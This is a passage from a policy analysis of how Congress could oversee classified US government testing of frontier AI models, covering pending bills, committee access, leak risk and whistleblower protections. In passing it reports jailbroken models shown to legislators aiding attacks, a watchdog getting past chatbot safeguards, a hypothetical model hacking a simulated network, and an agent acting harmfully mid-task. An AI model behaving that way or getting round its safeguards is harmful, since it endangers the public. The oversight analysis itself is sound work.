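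Giving access to only one committee was risky even when that committee was well informed. The House intelligence committee kept the 2011 paper from other members, and the atomic energy committee left Symington without facts he needed for his work on two other committees. The atomic energy committee's members also agreed so strongly about the value of nuclear power that they had little reason to press the AEC over the accident study. For AI, giving the records to both a security committee and a commerce or science committee would reduce the chance that one set of loyalties determined what Congress noticed, but it would also give more people access and somewhat increase the risk of leaks.

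Members also needed a way to act on a finding without leaking it. The atomic energy committee could get weapons changed without speaking publicly because it controlled legislation and nominations. Wyden and Udall knew the facts about the phone records but lacked the votes to act, and they could not explain what they knew to the people who might have changed that. A committee that learned of unfair treatment of AI developers would face the same difficulty if it lacked a majority for a new law and could not describe the problem publicly.

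## What Congress receives now, and what pending bills would add

Executive Order 14409 does not require officials to tell Congress anything about the models they review. Members therefore rely mostly on what AI companies and the administration choose to tell them. Several bills would partly change this. The most detailed, the FRONTIER Act, would give four committees prompt notice when the government restricts a model in an emergency, but would not require any report on the NSA's testing.

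### What the companies have told Congress

In April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic gave separate classified briefings to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. Anthropic was then holding back Mythos Preview because the model could quickly find and exploit serious security flaws, and OpenAI was releasing GPT-5.4-Cyber in stages. The briefings covered what such models meant for critical infrastructure, as well as a White House memo accusing China of copying American models on a large scale. OpenAI said it had briefed several House and Senate committees that week, and Anthropic said it regularly briefs congressional staff on what its models can do.

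At another briefing that month, committee members saw how jailbroken models could help someone carry out a school shooting or a bombing. Andy Ogles, a Republican from Tennessee, said afterwards that Congress was "light years behind".

The company briefings let staff question people who knew the models well, but each company chose what to present. A company also doesn't know how the NSA rated a competitor's model, so Congress could not use these briefings to check whether officials treat developers alike. The briefings may also depend on personal relationships. The committee's Republican chairman, Andrew Garbarino of New York, had been holding private roundtables with technology executives, and he will lose the chair in January.

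The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, gives it one source of test results that doesn't rely on the companies' goodwill. This year the office got past the safeguards of four chatbots. But it tested products already on sale and did not examine the government's own reviews.

### What the administration has told Congress

Members of Congress have had much less information about the government's side. In late June, when the administration was partly lifting its restrictions on Anthropic's models, the business news site PYMNTS reported that members had to guess what the administration's policy was.

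On 30 June Senator Ted Budd wrote to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, about reports that they had silenced CAISI. In the letter, which his office published as *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he argued that published findings help other researchers and warn businesses about unsafe Chinese models. Budd accepted that the NSA's expertise was critical. He asked officials to let CAISI publish where possible but did not ask them to send unpublished findings to Congress, and he set no deadline for a reply.

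The senators who wrote in August did set a 30-day deadline, which passed by the end of September. If officials answered either letter privately, the answer led to no visible change in policy. CAISI kept publishing evaluations of Chinese models, work that Budd had praised, but the administration had planned it before he wrote.

It is unclear whether any committee has read the framework. On 3 August the White House would not disclose who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed access to the framework as unresolved. Officials may have shown it to a committee in private, but if they haven't, the companies know more about the rules than the legislators who are supposed to oversee them.

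### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. About seven weeks earlier, they had released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the draft combined safety rules for frontier models with a three-year block on state laws about AI development. Groups representing industry, civil society and labour all opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The sponsors then put its core rules for frontier models into the FRONTIER Act.

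As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would receive most of the developers' reports. The heaviest duties would fall on "very large" developers, which over three years have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. They would have to hire a licensed independent organisation to assess how well they control catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of a specified kind, such as a cyberattack.

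The table shows what different audiences would receive.

| Event | Commerce Department | Congress | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model | The developer's report within 72 hours | Anonymised totals once a year, from January 2028 | No report required |
| Large developer's assessment of risks from using its own models internally | A summary about every three months | No report required | No report required |
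| Independent assessment of a very large developer | The assessor's report, at least every six months | The public version | A summary and a redacted report |
| Provisional emergency order | Issues the order | The order and its preliminary basis within three days | No publication required |
| Final emergency order | Issues the order | The order and the written finding within three days | The order, with explained redactions |

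Congress would get only anonymised and aggregated information about incidents, while state attorneys general could sign up to receive the developers' incident reports. If a model were stolen, the attorney general of Ohio could read the report on it, but the Senate commerce committee would see the theft only as part of a yearly total. The committee would have to know about the theft before it could ask for the full report, and an official who wanted to refuse might cite a clause limiting the reports to "personnel with a specific need to know".

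Congress would receive much more information when the government restricts a model. The Secretary of Commerce would be able to suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, first through a provisional order lasting up to 45 days and then through a renewable final order lasting 90 days. The Senate commerce committee, the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and the judiciary committees of both chambers would receive each order within three days. The material would have to be unclassified as far as practicable but could include a classified annex. The committees would also learn within seven days why an order had ended, and would receive a report on all orders at least twice a year.

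The three-day notice would matter most for provisional orders. The Secretary would not have to publish them, and courts could not review them until a final order followed, except on constitutional grounds. The developer could ask the Secretary for a hearing, and the bill would not stop it from announcing the order. But Congress would be the only outside body that officials had to inform. If Commerce had used such an order against Anthropic on 12 June, the four committees would have received it by 15 June, about two weeks before the government lifted the controls.

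They might still have received no test results. The bill requires a technical assessment only if the Secretary has published methods that bear on the finding, and a provisional order can go ahead without an assessment. An administration that wanted to avoid detailed questions from Congress would have a reason not to publish its methods.

The bill also does not mention the voluntary framework, the classified benchmark or covered frontier models. If the NSA's director designates a model, or a developer agrees to delay a launch after a call from the White House, there is no emergency order, so no one has to notify Congress. The bill would probably not have required notice of OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. However, it does make emergency orders the only lawful way for the executive branch to limit a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could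 therefore sue over some kinds of informal pressure, though a company that wants good relations with the government might prefer to comply. Officials could also argue that they had acted for another reason, such as keeping technology from foreigners.

None of the four committees that would receive the classified annex oversees the NSA. If the annex described an NSA test, the intelligence and armed services committees, which do oversee the agency, would not receive it. Neither would the House science committee, which oversees NIST.

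The bill exempts the independent assessments held by Commerce from the Freedom of Information Act, although very large developers must publish redacted copies. It has no similar exemption for incident reports, so a company that wanted a report withheld would have to rely on existing exemptions. If Commerce, the Attorney General or a participating state attorney general thinks a developer has redacted too much from an assessment, the Under Secretary can review the original. The bill gives congressional committees no such right. The Government Accountability Office would report to the two commerce committees every year, but only on the market for independent assessors and whether the assessors were independent of the industry.

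### Trahan's new version

The FRONTIER Act had 11 cosponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, write that Trahan is now reworking the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also expand safety incident reporting and add audits and disclosures about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

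The reported changes don't include better notice to Congress. Expanded incident reporting would give the Commerce Department more information, but Congress would benefit only if Trahan also replaced the yearly totals with something more specific. She could amend the bill so that committees also get the reports that state attorneys general can already receive under it, which would not add work for developers.

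### The other measures

Most of the other measures deal with testing or incidents. The table gives their status in early December. Any bill that has not become law by 3 January 2027 expires with the current Congress, and a member would have to reintroduce it.

| Measure | Status | What it would offer Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Its core rules for frontier models are now in the FRONTIER Act |
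| Bill to put CAISI into law | The House science committee approved it on 25 June 2026 | A testing centre with a basis in statute |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Before Congress in August 2026 | Notice of serious incidents |
| SAFE AI Act | Senator Mark Warner proposed it in July 2026 | A testing process led by NIST |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Introduced in the Senate in September 2025 | Data from compulsory tests and a plan for permanent oversight |
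| 2027 defence authorisation bill | Members were negotiating over AI provisions on 1 December 2026 | A possible vehicle for reporting duties |

The CAISI bill has the clearest support. The House science committee approved it unanimously, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). It would authorise $20 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2032. Congress provided up to $10 million for 2026. Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called the $20 million insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right amount. The bill would also name the centre the Center for AI Security and Innovation, which differs from both its old name and the one the administration chose in September.

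A statute would make it harder for an administration to abolish the centre or hand its work to another agency. To ensure that Congress receives the centre's findings, the law would also have to require the centre to send them, preferably without letting political appointees edit them first. The extra money could help Congress indirectly, since a centre with more staff could test more models and answer committees' questions, but only if the results reach Congress.

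The AI Incident Reporting Act would give Congress a more direct role. It would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and relevant committees after receiving a report of a serious incident, according to De Mooy. This would fill part of the gap left by the FRONTIER Act's anonymised totals. But the notices would cover only harm that has occurred or nearly occurred, so Congress would not be notified of a test that found a dangerous ability before release, or of one that officials had ignored.

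Warner's SAFE AI Act would have NIST lead a process for testing and verifying models, and would ban software meant to bypass their safeguards. Warner may become chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee in January. As chairman, he could press the NSA for its classified results, while his bill would place civilian testing under NIST, which answers to the Senate commerce committee. Maria Cantwell, that committee's senior Democrat, has proposed that developers promptly report incidents, including the discovery of dangerous cyber capabilities, which would make some findings reportable before anyone had misused the model. The effect on Congress would depend on whether the reports reached committees or stopped at an agency.

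Of the pending bills, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would go furthest towards testing AI on Congress's behalf. Its sponsors are two senators from opposite parties, Josh Hawley of Missouri and Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, and its stated purpose is to give Congress the "empirical data, lessons, and insights" it needs to oversee AI. The Department of Energy would run a programme that includes classified testing, and within 360 days would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. Developers could not deploy an advanced system without taking part in the programme, and violators would face steep daily fines, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

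This would give Congress much better evidence for writing a law, but not necessarily a record of each decision. A plan could summarise what the department had learned from 20 models without revealing that officials had treated one developer leniently. The NSA's benchmarking under the executive order would also stay the same unless Congress merged the two programmes.

The annual defence bill may be the best chance of passing a reporting duty soon, because Congress rarely fails to enact it. Legislators often attach the yearly intelligence authorisation, which can direct the spy agencies to report. Congress used this route in December 2019 to require reports on the software flaws that agencies keep secret. This year's public argument over AI in the defence bill has mainly concerned exports of advanced chips to China. The same legislation could include a short clause requiring the NSA to send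 each designation to named committees, though officials might object that it slowed their work or exposed their methods.

Democrats will still need Republican votes in January. With 56 Senate seats, they would need four more votes to end a filibuster, the delaying tactic that blocks most contested bills. If President Trump vetoed a bill and every member voted, they would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him. The parties may agree more easily on notice to committees than on new duties for companies, because Republicans such as Budd have already asked for more openness and members of both parties would receive the notices.

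### Closing the process to the public and opening it to Congress

No known pending measure would close the whole process to the public while giving Congress full access, and no prominent figure in Washington advocates the idea. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 does provide a precedent.

The same arrangement for AI would keep the framework, thresholds and findings from the public but give the responsible committees full access to them. Officials would not choose which reviews to report.

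The main advantage is that officials could share information with a committee without first deciding what was safe to publish. They could tell it which industrial controller a model had broken into, how often the model succeeded and what score triggered a review. With the whole record, the committee's staff could also check whether officials had treated similar models alike.

Developers might accept this more readily than publication. A company that supplied a version of its model with weakened safeguards would know who could read the results, and that its competitors could not. Companies already accept such an arrangement in foreign investment reviews.

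The administration would also gain something from full congressional access. The President could answer the charge of unaccountable secrecy without publishing any thresholds, and he could point to members of both parties who had seen the evidence. But he would have to give up control over what they saw. An administration that values secrecy because it leaves officials free to bargain with companies would dislike full access nearly as much as publication.

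The proposal is least convincing on the rules. Letting senators read the framework in a secure room does not help a small developer find out whether its next model needs review.

### De Mooy's statistics, summaries and sunset

De Mooy's proposal would give the public more information, and Congress less, than full congressional access would. The public would get annual figures, as well as prompt notice of any restriction that resulted from a review and the basis for it. Congress would receive unclassified summaries, while classified findings would stay with the executive branch.

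She also proposes a maximum length for the review, after which the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power to stop it. The developer would get a written explanation of any adverse decision, with narrow redactions for national security, and could appeal to another government authority. These rights would also help Congress, because officials would have to create a written record that a committee could later request, whereas an informal call to a company leaves much less to examine.

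De Mooy expects that officials may stop reporting, so she adds consequences. A missed report would require notice to an inspector general or Congress, and a public log would record any waivers or extensions granted in place of a report. If the failures continued, the review would end or require a new vote in Congress. The vote would give members leverage because officials would need a majority to renew the programme.

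Each step has a practical problem. Agencies such as the NSA, the Treasury and Commerce have inspectors general, but the White House does not, and one of its offices held the 30 records that the government refused to release in October. Notifying Congress would therefore be safer. A sunset has to be written into a statute, but the present review rests on an executive order, which the President can continue without a vote in Congress.

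An administration that disliked reviewing models could use the sunset to end the programme by not reporting, leaving the public with neither the tests nor the information. A better trigger might suspend only the government's power to delay or restrict models and keep the tests going. Officials would then be unable to abuse that power, but they would also be unable to use it against a dangerous model that appeared during the suspension.

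Even if officials reported on time, unclassified summaries would leave Congress unable to check some decisions. If a summary showed that one model went ahead after ten days and another waited 30, members could ask why, but they would not have the scores to judge the answer. Full access would give members those scores, while De Mooy's package would let developers and voters ask questions too. One law could do both by requiring officials to publish the rules, figures and restrictions and to send the detailed findings to committees.

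### The new caucus and a possible select committee

In November, House members of both parties launched the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Its chairs, according to Lau and colleagues, are Democrats George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and Republican Nathaniel Moran of Texas. More than two dozen members have joined. They plan to help write AI bills and to act as a rapid-response group when an AI system malfunctions or someone compromises it. They would use their contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to find out what happened.

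That could be useful in the first days after an incident, when nobody has published a report and committees are still arranging hearings. OpenAI, for example, published its technical report on the Hugging Face attack about six weeks afterward. The caucus could also help find the Republican votes that any bill will need. But a caucus is an informal group of members. It cannot issue subpoenas or send bills to the House floor, and no agency has to answer it. It will hear only what its contacts are willing to share, which is also the weakness of the company briefings. If seven of its members also sit on the House oversight committee, they could make a formal request under the 1928 statute, but their rights would come from that committee.

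A select committee could do far more, depending on the resolution that created it. The House can set one up by majority vote, without the Senate or the President, and decide whether to give it subpoena power, a budget and staff. The select committee on climate change that the House created in 2019 could not issue subpoenas or send legislation to the floor. The select committee on China, created in 2023, also could not send legislation to the floor, but it could issue subpoenas and did so in 2025 to seek information from three Chinese telecommunications companies.

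A committee modeled on the China committee could collect and compare AI testing records from Commerce, the Treasury, the NSA and the developers. It could also hire a few cleared computer scientists, instead of leaving several committees to compete for them. Officials could still claim that the NSA's results belonged with the intelligence committees, so the resolution would have to explicitly give the new committee access to them and reserve seats for members of the committees that already oversee the agencies.

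The incoming committee leaders lobbying against a select committee could lose jurisdiction as well as prestige. If the select committee could write legislation, it would take bills on frontier models away from the commerce and science committees. If it could only investigate, those committees would keep the bills, but the select committee would have to persuade other committees to act on any problem it found. A joint committee would combine both chambers' investigations but would also need the Senate's agreement.

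The House usually adopts its rules at the start of a new Congress. It created the climate committee in its January 2019 rules, and it voted to create the China committee within days of electing a Speaker in January 2023. A select committee on AI created on either timetable would exist several weeks before the Super Intelligence Force's deadline of 12 February.

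## How congressional access can fail, shown on one finding

Suppose government testers give an unreleased AI model ten attempts to take over a simulated company network, and it succeeds six times. They put the score in a draft report on day 20 of a 30-day review, and the developer plans to release the model on day 31. An official reads the draft and wants the final report to say "limited capability" instead of giving the score. This case is invented, but critics told the Associated Press that they fear edits of this kind at the Commerce Department's testing centre.

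The official might have an honest reason for the phrase "limited capability". Simulated networks often lack the defenders and alarms of a real one, and ten runs give only a rough idea of a model's success rate. For six successes in ten, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 88%. But attackers can try more than once. If the true rate is 60% and each attempt is independent, three attempts give a 94% chance of at least one success. A fair report would give the score and describe the test's limits. Readers who see only the phrase cannot tell whether the official was correcting an exaggeration or hiding a danger.

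### The finding under four designs

In the table, each design after the first adds people to those in the row above.

| Design | Who could spot the softened wording | Who could act before release | What could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive only | Testers, their managers and other agencies that see the score | The executive, or the developer by waiting | The whole finding, from officials or the developer |
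| Gang of Eight | Eight legislators, if their briefing includes the score | The eight, mostly by objecting in private | Whatever the briefing contained, from eight more people |
| Full committees with cleared technical staff | Staff who can compare the draft with the final report | Committees, by questioning officials and testers | The whole finding, from many more readers |
| Committees plus a public notice of the outcome | Outside testers, once they can use the model | Customers and network defenders, if the notice comes before release | The same as with committees alone, though officials have already published the outcome |

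If only the executive branch sees the finding, any check has to come from colleagues. The NSA's director must consult several other officials before designating a model, and one of them might ask what happened to the score. The testers would notice the change but might be afraid to object. In April the testing centre lost a director within days. Hindustan Times reports that some officials attributed his removal to the administration's feud with Anthropic, where he had been a researcher. His departure had no reported connection to a test result, but it suggests that the head of testing has little job security.

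The Gang of Eight includes the leaders who schedule votes, so its members could put real pressure on the White House if they noticed the problem. Jane Harman, a California Democrat, attended Gang of Eight briefings on the NSA's warrantless surveillance. Officials told her that the programme complied with the law and that she could not discuss it with anyone, including her staff. The legal blog Balkinization (2008) relays her account that she felt free to consult experts only after the *New York Times* exposed the programme, and that she first learned it might be illegal when she called a former CIA general counsel. A leader who heard "limited capability" from a senior official would be in much the same position.

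Oral briefings also lose detail. The CIA's *Sharing Secrets with Lawmakers*, a 1997 study that draws on interviews with officials, legislators and staff, describes a 1993 briefing on Haiti for senators. Whenever a senator arrived late, the analyst had to summarise his prepared statement again, and each summary was shorter. By the end, one observer said, "all nuance had disappeared".

In *Congress's Right to Counsel in Intelligence Oversight*, Clark (2011) criticises congressional leaders for accepting the ban on consulting staff. She proposes that the intelligence committees adopt rules letting their leaders share restricted briefings with cleared staff, and the blog Point of Order (2011) largely agrees. Congress could adopt such rules without passing a law, although the White House might respond by telling the leaders less.

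Technical staff on a full committee would have a much better chance of catching the edit, provided they received the testers' draft as well as the final report. Committees have sometimes used such staff work to change a decision in time. In 1987 the Senate Intelligence Committee began examining a new missile treaty with the Soviet Union. It produced a 350-page classified report on how well American agencies could monitor the treaty, and according to the CIA study, negotiators had to rework parts of the inspection terms as a result. But that treaty needed the Senate's approval, and a developer can release a model without a vote in Congress. In the ten days left in the example, a committee could question the official and the testers, or ask the developer to wait.

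A committee that is sent everything may not read it. In 1995 each intelligence committee received about 5,000 intelligence publications, and according to the CIA study nobody read most of them. Staff would be more likely to notice the edit if the law required testers to mark every change to a score or conclusion made after their first draft.

A public notice would make the edit riskier for the official. If the government announced that the model had limited capability, and Britain's AI Security Institute published a much higher rating a month later, the official would have to explain the difference. In the meantime, a hospital that believed the notice might put off a security update. The official would be safer publishing only the decision, for example that the developer may proceed, and saying nothing about the model's ability. Outside testers would then have less to contradict, so more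 of the checking would fall to the committees.

### A toy calculation of the leak risk

More readers mean more chances of a leak. The table below gives a toy calculation, not an estimate. It assumes each of *n* readers leaks independently with the same probability *p*. The chance that nobody leaks is then (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Readers | If *p* is 0.1% | If *p* is 1% | If *p* is 5% |
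|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (the Gang of Eight) | 1% | 8% | 34% |
| 40 (one committee and its cleared staff, roughly) | 4% | 33% | 87% |
| 535 (every voting member of Congress) | 41% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

At 1% per reader, two committees with 40 readers each would bring the risk to 55%. Adding three technical experts to the Gang of Eight would raise it only from 8% to about 10%. On these numbers, a few experts add much less risk than a second committee does.

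Nobody has measured *p*, and the risk in the table depends heavily on it. The assumption that readers leak independently is also doubtful, because they respond to the same events, such as a scandal or an election, so leaks may come in clusters. In the extreme case, where either everyone leaks or nobody does, a 1% risk stays at 1% however many people read the finding. But people in a large group may be more willing to leak because investigators will have more suspects. In that case *p* would rise with *n*, and the table would understate the risk of a large group.

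The calculation also leaves out everyone in the executive branch who already knows the secret. If 200 officials and contractors had read the finding, the chance of a leak would already be 87% at the 1% rate, and telling a committee of 40 would raise it only to 91%. If just 20 had read it, telling the same committee would raise the chance from 18% to 45%. The argument against telling Congress is therefore strongest for secrets that very few people already know.

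Leaking the commands the model used would also do much more harm than leaking its score. So all the committee's members could see the score, while only two or three technical staff examined the commands at the testing site.

### Whether Congress leaks more than the executive

The available evidence suggests that most leaks come from the executive branch. The best count, now 40 years old, is from a Senate Intelligence Committee study that found 147 disclosures of classified information in eight leading newspapers in the first six months of 1986. It attributed 9% of them, or about 13, to Congress. The law professor David Pozen cites the study in *The Leaky Leviathan* (2013) but notes that it remains unpublished. The committee also had an interest in the result. According to *Congress Must Strengthen National Security Oversight*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, former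 CIA director George Tenet put the executive branch's share at 95%. Tenet had reason to know, but he had also worked for the Senate committee before joining the CIA.

In a Harvard survey from the mid-1980s, 42% of the current and former senior officials who answered said they had leaked information to the press at least once. Only half of those asked replied, and the question was not specifically about classified information.

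None of this proves that a legislator is less likely to leak than an official, because far more people in the executive have access to secrets. If 1% of the people with access worked in Congress and they produced 9% of the leaks, they would leak at nine times the average rate. Newer figures do not settle the question, because the Justice Department's yearly totals of reported suspected leaks do not separate congressional committees from agencies, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2019).

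Clark found that Congress had disclosed classified information far less often than the executive branch, and that members had done so more often than their staff. Pozen calls her study the most careful he has seen, though it still relies on anecdotes. If she is right, giving access to a cleared computer scientist on staff would add less risk than giving it to another legislator. Staff are also easier to prosecute than members. James Wolfe, the Senate Intelligence Committee's head of security, went to prison for lying to the FBI about his contacts with reporters, although prosecutors did not charge him with leaking classified information.

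Many officials interviewed for the CIA study thought Congress protected secrets well, with some exceptions. When one analyst reminded a member with no background in national security that a briefing was classified, the member replied, "Well, I'm declassifying it," and staff had to stop her.

Congress can lose access over even an alleged leak. In June 2025 the White House decided to limit the classified information it shared with Congress after intelligence reached the press. House Speaker Mike Johnson blamed Democrats, while Senator Chuck Schumer asked what President Trump was hiding, according to Axios' *"Leaks are a problem"* (2025). In 2020 the Director of National Intelligence also cited leaks when he cut back in-person briefings on election interference. The Cipher Brief's *Dead Drop* asked why members could not leak written reports just as easily. A statutory right to specific documents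 would make such limits harder to defend, but Congress might still need years in court to enforce that right.

### Members who know but may not speak

In the example, a senator who had seen the score could read "limited capability" in a public notice and be unable to explain what was wrong with it. Under the formal procedure for releasing classified information, the President would have five days to object, which alone would take up half the time left before the model's release.

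Congress could speed this up by changing its own rules. Just Security notes that the onerous steps come from House and Senate rules and that the Constitution does not require them. New rules could let a committee immediately publish one fixed sentence, such as a statement that it had seen the full finding and disagreed with the published outcome. The sentence would not reveal a score, but attackers could guess from it that the model was more capable than the government had admitted. If publication needed votes from both parties, the President's party could block it.

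Committees and agencies could agree in advance on what members may say. One congressional staffer told the CIA study that such agreements discourage leaks because they give both sides in a debate something to use openly. But the agency can refuse, and committees have their own habits of secrecy. In 2013 the Senate Intelligence Committee stopped its former general counsel, Vicki Divoll, from speaking to a news site on the record about how the committee works, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Candid Look at the Senate Intelligence Committee* (2013).

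### Too little technical expertise

A dramatic demonstration can influence legislators more than a score. Representative August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, saw last April what jailbroken models could do and said that a short time typing in questions had produced something "very scary" (News' *OpenAI, Anthropic brief US House Committee over new AI models* (2026)). Demonstrations are useful, but whoever chooses one can make a model look more or less dangerous. An official could just as easily show the committee one of the four failed runs.

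Experts would know to ask for the other nine runs and for what happened during them. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that a tester who checks only the final result can miss a serious mistake along the way. For example, an agent might book the right flight but do something harmful while booking it. POGO found that the House Intelligence Committee's staff mostly serve the chair and the senior minority member, so ordinary members may have nobody to ask about these problems.

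The Government Accountability Office, which already employs technologists, could regularly check a sample of completed reviews to see whether the final reports matched the scores. It would probably get the Commerce Department's records more easily than the NSA's. McClanahan (2024), in *Testimony Before the House of Representatives Legislative Branch Appropriations Subcommittee*, argues that the office has legal authority over all federal agencies, but that the intelligence agencies have, with few exceptions, denied that its audits apply to them. A new law could state that the audits cover AI testing. An audit would still come too late to stop the release in the example, though the prospect of one might deter the official.

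Congress's Office of Technology Assessment employed scientists to study technical questions for both chambers from the early 1970s until 1995, when a new Republican majority defunded it. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so reviving it would mainly require funding. In 1987 the office gave Congress a classified study of President Reagan's missile defence programme. It published most of the study the next year, after a long argument with the Pentagon over what to declassify. That pace would suit a study of whether a hacking benchmark measures the right abilities, but it would be too slow for judging one model before release.

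Cleared outside experts could respond faster if a committee kept a few on call. But many people who understand frontier models work for the developers or may want to later, and the executive branch decides who gets a clearance.

Agencies can also threaten the committee's experts. In 2014 the CIA asked the Justice Department to consider criminal charges over the conduct of Senate staff who were investigating its interrogations. The department declined to open a case. The Senate Judiciary Committee (2016) held a hearing on how such threats affect the separation of powers. Congress could provide lawyers for its staff and require agencies to notify committee leaders when they refer staff to the Justice Department, but it cannot stop agencies from reporting what they believe is a crime.

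### Relying on the agency's own summaries

The score would stay in the report to Congress under a law like the one that bars officials from changing the nuclear laboratory directors' letters. Intelligence agencies have followed a similar principle when other officials complained about analysis going to Congress. "If you tell us it's wrong, we'll fix it," one intelligence official said in the CIA study, but an official who merely disliked a finding could not stop it from going to Congress.

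The same study gives reason not to assume that the testers are always right. A senior intelligence official estimated that about 20% of policymakers' complaints had merit. Congressional staff said that analysts rarely pointed out when their evidence was thin, and some officials accused the analysts of presenting the worst case. A committee should therefore read the official's objection as well as the score. A rule against altering the report does not stop an official from pressuring the testers before they sign it.

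An inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog, could look for such pressure by comparing drafts and interviewing staff. If an inspector general reports a particularly serious problem to the agency's head, the law requires the agency to send that report to Congress within seven days. But an investigation would probably take longer than the ten days in the example. Inspectors general can also be fired. President Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025 without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires.

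Testers could also go to Congress themselves. A 2012 law protects most civilian federal employees who report an effort to distort technical findings, if they reasonably believe the effort breaks the law or seriously endangers public safety. But testers at the Commerce Department have legal protection for giving classified information to Congress only if an agency outside the intelligence community classified it and the information does not reveal intelligence sources or methods. If the NSA had classified the score, a Commerce tester who took it to a senator would not have that protection.

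Through a separate route that Congress created in 1998, NSA employees can take an urgent concern to an inspector general, who assesses it before it goes to the intelligence committees. The Senate had earlier voted 98 to 1 for a bill telling federal employees they could give Congress classified information about misconduct, but the Clinton administration called that provision unconstitutional, according to a 1998 hearing of the Senate Intelligence Committee.

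The 1998 route can also fail when the complaint concerns powerful people. In 2019 an inspector general found a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine credible and urgent, but the acting Director of National Intelligence withheld it from Congress for several weeks. Whistleblowers also risk losing their clearances and, as a result, their careers. Congress banned that form of retaliation in 2014, but employees mostly must seek a remedy within the executive branch. McClanahan (2020), a lawyer who represents such employees, told Congress that they face many obstacles even in hiring a lawyer. Congress could let testers take classified findings directly to any committee with jurisdiction and sue over retaliation, although a president might again object on constitutional grounds.

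### Partisan use

A member could use a finding selectively to embarrass the President or a company that supported him. The CIA study describes a case from 1987. After the agency briefed several committees on the Japanese company Toshiba's sales of submarine technology to the Soviet Union, Republican representatives smashed a Toshiba video recorder with a sledgehammer on the Capitol steps. CIA analysts later found signs of more violations, but the State and Defense Departments were not persuaded. The agency kept briefing a small group of representatives who wanted sanctions, and the most damaging information reached the press. The original allegations were true, but many observers concluded that the CIA had taken sides.

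In the AI example, one party could announce that the government had approved a hacking weapon, and the other could reply that the test involved a network with no defenders. Both statements would be accurate. Giving both parties' staff the same written report at the same meeting would prevent officials from favouring one side, but members could still choose the part that suited them.

Requiring votes from both parties before a committee published anything would prevent some abuse but would also let the President's allies protect him. Party leaders can also influence who sits on the committee. In January 2023 Speaker Kevin McCarthy kept two prominent Democrats, Adam Schiff and Eric Swalwell, off the House Intelligence Committee. They called it political revenge, while McCarthy argued that they had misused their positions. Congress could give each party an equal number of technical staff so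 that the majority could not control all the expert advice.

### Lobbying and financial interests

The developer in the example could lose money each week of delay, so it would have a strong reason to persuade committee members that the test was unrealistic. A competitor might lobby for a longer review. AI investors and executives also spend heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political group launched in 2025, announced more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

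Companies sometimes lobby to preserve oversight. OpenAI urged officials to keep the Commerce Department's testing centre, while David Sacks, then a White House adviser, warned that overzealous testing could slow the release of new models. Developers also know things that committees need to hear, including real faults in a test, so a ban on contact during a review would deprive Congress of useful information. Committees could instead record every contact about a pending review and invite the testers to answer the company's claims. The records would not show the influence of a campaign donation made months earlier, or of a job that a staff member hopes to get.

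Some members could also profit from what they read. A finding that delayed an important model might move the share price of its developer or of a chip maker. In 2020 Senator Richard Burr stepped aside as chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee while the FBI investigated stock sales he made just before the pandemic crashed the market. Prosecutors did not charge him. A 2012 law bars members from trading on confidential information from their work, but it is hard to prove why someone sold a share. Congress could require members and staff to sell their AI and chip shares before they read any findings, though the rule would also have to cover their spouses.

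### Officials who write less down

Access could also make the records worse. In the CIA study, one intelligence official said that analysts are "more guarded" when they brief Congress because they have little control over what happens to the information afterwards. But several analysts said they checked their work more carefully because legislators might one day examine it. The study does not measure which effect is larger.

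Officials can also move sensitive material into documents that Congress does not receive. In the 1990s, the intelligence committees got most reports written for general circulation, but not the President's Daily Brief or memos for senior White House staff. In the example, the official could leave "limited capability" in the report for Congress and put the score in a private memo. A law could prevent this by requiring that the committees receive every document that states a test result, whatever its title or intended reader, but the White House might claim executive privilege over its own memos.

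A telephone call leaves even fewer records for Congress to request. Federal law requires agencies to keep adequate records of their decisions, but officials can ignore it. In March 2025 senior officials used the messaging app Signal to discuss a planned attack in Yemen, and some of the messages were set to delete automatically. The public learned of the chat only because someone had added a journalist by mistake.

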